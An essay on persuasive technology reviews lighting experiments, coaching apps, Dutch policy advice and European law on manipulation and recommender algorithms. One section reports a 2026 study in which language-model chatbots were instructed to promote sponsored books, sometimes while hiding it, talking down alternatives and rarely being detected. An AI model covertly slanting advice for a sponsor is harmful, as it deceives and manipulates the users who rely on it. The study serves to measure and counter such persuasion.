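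Participants with the lamp used 544 watts on average, 21 per cent less than the 692 watts used by those who read numbers. The researchers also distracted half the participants by making them press a key whenever they heard an odd number. This raised the average time per task from 38.7 to 52 seconds among people who read numbers, but only from 35.1 to 36.9 seconds among those with the lamp, which was not a significant increase.

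The experiment shows that people can use coloured light with little effort. It does not show hidden influence, because the researchers had explained the lamp beforehand and asked everyone to save energy. The colours also had an advantage unrelated to being ambient, because red and green showed directly whether consumption was high, while people given numbers had to compare them to find out. Kool and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the Wattson meter works, although no participant used a Wattson or heated a real home.

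An earlier experiment by Ham and colleagues is more relevant to the worry. According to Maan and colleagues, the researchers showed people feedback too briefly for them to notice it consciously, and it worked as well as numerical feedback.

Timmer and colleagues respond that designers of smart environments must make an extra effort to inform users, for example by building systems that can explain their own behaviour. Providers may fear that openness will spoil the effect, and Compen, Ham and Spahn cite evidence that people who feel a technology threatens their autonomy sometimes do the opposite of what it recommends. The lamp experiment gives some reason for optimism, because people who knew exactly what the light was for still saved more energy than people who were shown numbers. They also shared the goal of saving energy, which may be why they did not resist.

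### Chatbots that promote sponsored books

The e-coaches of 2015 mostly gave scores, badges and short tips. A chatbot built on a large language model can hold a conversation and fit its arguments to what the user has just written. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well such a chatbot can promote a sponsor's products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to each choose one title from a catalogue of about 5,500. One in five books, chosen at random, was sponsored, and most participants did not know this.

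Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five leading language models of early 2026. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. The last column of the table shows what share of the books people named were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
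|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversational format alone made little difference. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the models to persuade. The models then praised the sponsored books and added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. Participants chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives like this, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the models used.

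These results are most relevant to the worry about hidden interests. Providers such as Mint and Yunoo had a motive to slant their advice, and Salvi and colleagues show that slanted advice can be very effective while few people recognise it. Kool and colleagues write in their 2015 book that people become less susceptible to an influence once they know about it. The experiment complicates this point, because hiding the promotion forced the models to tone it down, which made it less effective. A provider might still prefer the hidden version, which was much more effective than neutral descriptions and harder to detect than open promotion.

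The result for the warning and labels is a problem for anyone who relies on openness, including Timmer and his co-authors. More than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored book, and the reduction of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The warning and labels may still have helped modestly, since the researchers sized the groups to detect differences of about ten points, and the people with and without labels took part in separate studies a few weeks apart.

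The stakes were also low, because the chatbot's sponsored titles came from books that matched the reader's request. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the rest. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was only about 5 percentage points lower. People might react more strongly to slanted advice about a loan or a medicine. The experiment also lasted a single session, whereas someone may use an e-coach for months and come to trust it more, or stop trusting it.

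Warnings have had more success in politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly showed some participants a general warning before a language model tried to change their attitudes or beliefs in conversation. In one study, another group also learned the model's specific motives. The intervention gave people some protection. People may resist more easily when they already hold a political opinion than when they are choosing among books they have never read. If so, a warning would help least when people depend most on the adviser, as they often do with a coach.

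## Safeguards proposed to Dutch policymakers and what followed

Most of the safeguards Timmer and his colleagues proposed depend on telling people how a website or app influences them. A few would limit what providers may do, regardless of what users know. European law now includes rules similar to some proposals of both kinds. Many other researchers and campaigners also wanted such rules, so this does not show that the Dutch reports influenced the legislation.

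### Awareness and alternatives

In their 2012 policy brief, van ’t Hof and colleagues argued that online consumer protection should cover people's choice of information as well as their privacy. They asked the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science and the Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation to act through existing programmes on digital skills and media literacy.

The brief contains four recommendations. The first is that government and schools should make internet users aware that companies select what they see, because people cannot question a selection they do not notice. Another is that providers should be open about the profiles they keep and how these change the service. For example, a site could list the categories used to choose a user's advertisements or explain why it suggested a particular friend.

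The other two recommendations were meant to reduce dependence on a few large companies. The government should encourage alternative providers, so that people who dislike one company's selection can go elsewhere. Users should also be able to move the content they have built up on one service to another, which is known as data portability.

The four proposals depend on each other, because learning how a search engine filters its results helps a person little if there is no alternative to switch to. None of them bans any practice by providers. Van ’t Hof and colleagues expected regulation to come mostly from the interplay between innovative providers and critical users, with the government in a supporting role.

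In their book, Van 't Hof and colleagues also suggest that individuals keep separate accounts for work, private life and hobbies, make backups, and play providers off against each other. This would help the "controllers" in their interviews, who already spent time on their settings, more than the "followers", who needed more protection.

### Quality criteria for coaching apps

In the foreword to the 2015 book on e-coaches, Melanie Peters, the institute's director, recalls discovering that a pre-installed app on her new smartphone had been tracking her activity for weeks, and asking the shop to help her switch it off. In the book, Kool and colleagues looked for guidance in the codes of conduct of human coaches, which require expertise, integrity, responsibility, and respect for the client's privacy and autonomy. App makers had no such code and no duty of professional confidentiality.

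In a research brief on the book, the Rathenau Instituut (2015) made five recommendations:

1. Consumer organisations and app developers should agree on quality criteria and a seal of approval, to protect users from wrong or ineffective advice.
2. Developers and governments should prepare for stricter privacy law. Encryption, for instance, could ensure that only the user's own device can read the data.
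3. Providers should have to disclose which techniques of persuasion an e-coach uses, so that users keep their autonomy.
4. A government should make an e-coach mandatory only if it first shows that this is justified.
5. Regulators should investigate how coaching apps make money, and governments should oblige providers to be open about it, because commercial interests can slant the advice.

The fifth recommendation in the Dutch original, the Rathenau Instituut's *Waarborg de kwaliteit van digitale coaches* (2014), names two regulators, the Authority for Consumers and Markets and the Authority for the Financial Markets.

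The third recommendation is the most original, but it would be hard to apply without an agreed list of techniques. Without one, a provider could write "motivating feedback" and leave out that the app makes people afraid of losing a streak. The fourth recommendation binds only governments, although the case studies also gave reasons to worry about employers and insurers.

Timmer and colleagues partly filled this gap in a conference paper published the same year, in which their calls for agreement and for caution with mandatory use applied to any provider. They also proposed systems that explain themselves and an information leaflet for users. But these were appeals to designers and providers, with nobody to enforce them.

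### The comparison with gene editing

Van Est and colleagues wrote their 2016 essay for a global summit of national ethics committees, not for Dutch policymakers. They asked why rules on altering human embryos were so much more developed than rules on altering human behaviour. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and forbids any that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. No comparable treaty covered persuasive technology, and the nearest rules were on data protection.

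The essay attributes the difference to where each technology operates. Gene editing works inside the body, and people were debating "designer babies" long before anyone could make one. Computers seemed to be tools outside the body, so people debated the data that organisations collected. Privacy began as a human rights issue, but from around 1980 international rules also had to keep data flowing across borders for trade. Those rules cover how organisations should handle data much more fully than how they may use it to steer people.

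Van Est and colleagues point to two weaknesses in this approach. Data protection law covers information about individuals, while companies often use group profiles, which can still affect anyone who matches them. People also find it hard to object to an influence they cannot see. In Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven, cameras and microphones were used to detect signs of aggression, and the system adjusted the street lighting to encourage better behaviour. Visitors whom the system flagged had little chance of finding out why. The essay therefore calls for control over how smart environments shape behaviour, as well as over personal data.

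The comparison helps explain why politicians neglected persuasive technology, but it is less useful for deciding how to regulate it. Article 13 forbids one recognisable act, which hardly anyone could perform safely in 1997, and Van Est and colleagues accept that gene editing is easy to renounce while it remains unsafe. Persuasive technology was already in daily use, and many people were glad to have it. It also ranges from step counters to feeds that keep people awake at night, so a single ban would either miss most of it or forbid many harmless and helpful uses.

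### Gaps in supervision

In answer to the Dutch Senate's question, Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Opwaarderen* that an ethics committee alone would not be enough, because ministries and companies might leave their problems to it and wait. They found that supervision was better developed for privacy than for other values such as autonomy, equal treatment and human dignity, which received only limited attention.

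They wanted existing regulators to first work out what their powers allowed them to do about such problems, and to agree who was responsible where their fields overlapped. They did not ask for a new regulator. They also proposed that a working group of several ministries study how to protect fundamental rights, including at European level, where people were asking whether digital technology needed its own version of the Oviedo Convention. The Council of Europe opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature in 2024. It obliges its parties to respect individual autonomy but contains nothing as specific as Article 13.

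In 2018, Timmer and three colleagues gave an example of the gap. The Dutch data protection authority had ruled on employers who collect personal data through wearable devices, but there was no ruling on whether employers may use the devices to steer behaviour. An employer could comply with the rules on step data and still pressure employees to walk more. But Timmer and colleagues thought compelling technology could be acceptable when people choose it themselves, as with software that forces them to take breaks, or when one person's behaviour endangers others. Some people defend mandatory speed limiters in cars because speeding endangers others.

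### How far informed users can protect themselves

In 2012, Van 't Hof and colleagues warned that if a site asks permission for everything, enthusiasts and followers will click "yes" without reading, while controllers and rejecters will give up on the site. Neither group makes the considered choice the request is meant to produce. This weakens their own proposals too, since an explanation of a profile also takes time to read.

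*De prijs van gratis internet* (Das, Wals and colleagues, 2025), a study of online tracking for the House of Representatives, found that the situation had not improved much. Linda Kool co-wrote it, but Timmer did not. Some websites and apps start tracking before people have agreed, or continue after they have refused, in which case more awareness would not help them. Others ask for consent through complicated banners that do not meet the legal requirements. The law is also unclear about when consent is informed, free and unambiguous.

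Disclosure can also fail even when people see it. In Salvi and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the warning and labels made sponsored books easier to recognise but did not clearly make people less likely to choose them.

Disclosure is still worth requiring even if almost no users read it, because regulators, journalists and competitors can use it too. If a provider has to state its revenue model and persuasion techniques in a leaflet, they can compare the leaflet with what the app does, and it can serve as evidence against the company if it lied.

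Das and colleagues doubt that more information and stricter enforcement will be enough. They set out three directions for policy. The first improves protection within the present system, and the other two would change how websites earn money. With contextual advertising, a site matches advertisements to the page rather than the visitor, so it no longer needs a profile. With paid services, people must pay for access and are not tracked. Das and colleagues call this "pay or nay", as opposed to "pay or okay", where people who do not pay accept tracking. They want politicians to debate both of these changes seriously, although the Netherlands could not bring about either on its own. Paid services would also exclude people who cannot afford them, so Das and colleagues suggest looking into financial support.

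### Counterparts in European law

Of the proposed safeguards, data portability most clearly matches what followed. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people obtain the data they have provided to a company and take it to another service. The right does not cover conclusions the company has drawn from that data, and using it does not move a user's friends to the new service.

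The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms must also explain the main criteria they use to recommend content, and the largest must offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. This last requirement goes further than the 2012 brief, which called for openness but not for alternative selections. However, the Act's design rules apply only to platforms where users share content with the public, so they do not cover most coaching apps and smart lamps.

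The AI Act is broader in one respect, because its ban on harmful manipulation applies to AI systems of any kind. Since February 2025, the ban has covered techniques that work below the level of consciousness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to do so. It probably would not cover a lamp that makes someone sleepy without their knowledge, or a chatbot that talks a reader into a sponsored novel. Timmer and colleagues would object to both, because their test is whether people knew and agreed, not how much harm followed. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left this ban in force.

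| Proposal | Closest European rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | The GDPR's right to move one's data | Conclusions drawn about the user, and contacts |
| Openness about profiles | Access to personal data under the GDPR; explanations of advertisements and recommendations under the DSA | An account of how a profile changed what one person saw |
| Alternative providers | The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms | A duty for social networks to connect with rivals |
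| Systems that explain themselves | Information about important automated decisions under the GDPR | Everyday influence by apps and devices |
| Openness about revenue models | Labels for advertising and paid search rankings | A general explanation of how a service earns money |
| Quality criteria for e-coaches | Rules for medical devices | Ordinary lifestyle and budgeting apps |
| Justification of mandatory e-coaches | Human rights law, which limits government interference in private life | A specific rule, and equal limits on employers and insurers |
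| Disclosure of persuasion techniques | None | The whole proposal |
| Agreement on goals and methods, with an information leaflet | None | The whole proposal |

The proposals that deal most directly with persuasion have no counterpart in law. European law regulates data, platforms and serious harm, but no general rule requires the maker of a coaching app to tell users how the app tries to change them. Employers face some limits, because an employee's consent rarely counts as free under the GDPR and the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work. Neither law settles whether an employer may set a health goal for its staff and use an app to push them towards it.

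The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to strengthen consumer protection online, but it is not yet law. According to the Rathenau Instituut's 2026 position paper *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* ("Don't ban, but adapt"), existing rules are under pressure from the Commission's drive to simplify them and from tension with the United States. The paper notes that 127 civil society organisations opposed the Commission's plan to simplify the rules on data, and that the Dutch government also had concerns about it.

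### A ban on harmful algorithms

The position paper is a response to the coalition agreement that the Dutch parties D66, VVD and CDA published on 30 January 2026. The parties want to work within Europe towards a ban on "addictive, polarising and antidemocratic algorithms", but they do not explain in the agreement what the ban would cover.

The institute had just studied such algorithms for the House of Representatives. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, van Eeden and colleagues, 2026) describes how, since 2016, many large platforms have ranked posts by expected engagement, such as likes, comments and viewing time. More engagement brings in more advertising revenue. Ranking posts this way also lets foreign governments use networks of fake accounts to make a message look popular, so that the algorithm spreads it further. The report recommends changing how platforms work, giving regulators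 and researchers more data, and making elections and citizens more resilient.

In its position paper, the Rathenau Instituut considers three possible targets for a ban. The first is polarising or antidemocratic content. Criminal law already forbids defamation and incitement to hatred or violence, but the European Court of Human Rights protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs. A ban on lawful but divisive posts would therefore conflict with freedom of expression.

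A ban could instead target effects on users, but somebody would have to prove them. The institute cites a 2025 study by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter's algorithm recommended posts that made American users feel worse about people with other political views. It is unknown whether this holds for Dutch users, and only the platforms have the data to find out. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues has the same limitation, although it shows that outsiders can sometimes measure effects without a platform's help.

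That leaves the design of the algorithms. The institute accepts that engagement-based ranking gives extra reach to emotional content and to far-right extremist statements, including among people who never looked for them. It still prefers changing the algorithms to banning them, because people need some way of filtering the mass of posts and every alternative has drawbacks of its own, some of them unknown. It advises parliament to:

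- defend and use existing laws such as the DSA;
- ask platforms which alternative designs they have tested, and why they rejected them;
- press for interoperability, so that other companies can offer their own algorithms on existing platforms;
- have platforms obliged to offer several types of algorithm;
- support decentralised networks, which governments could also use themselves.

The third and fifth options resemble the call for alternative providers in the 2012 brief, though different people wrote them fourteen years later.

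A narrower ban, forbidding large platforms to rank posts by expected engagement unless a user asks for it, would avoid some of the institute's objections. Nobody would have to remove a lawful post, so the ban would conflict much less with free expression. A regulator would have to check which signals the algorithm uses, which is difficult but easier than proving that a feed polarised someone. The ban would also protect people who never open their settings, whereas a duty to offer alternatives mainly helps people who look for them.

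The case is even stronger for addictive algorithms, which the position paper does not cover. A feed that keeps a teenager scrolling through cat videos raises no question about political speech, and the teenager may well want to stop. By the standard of Timmer and his colleagues, the user's goal plainly conflicts with the provider's.

The main difficulty with this kind of ban is deciding what would replace engagement. A like or a long viewing time can also show that a post was useful, so a law would have to separate signals that platforms now mix. A chronological feed rewards accounts that post constantly, and a feed based on surveys of what users value might fail in ways nobody has yet seen. The institute wants platforms to try changes on limited groups of users and compare those groups with users who keep the old version. Lawmakers could require such trials before a ban takes full effect,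 as long as independent researchers can see the results.
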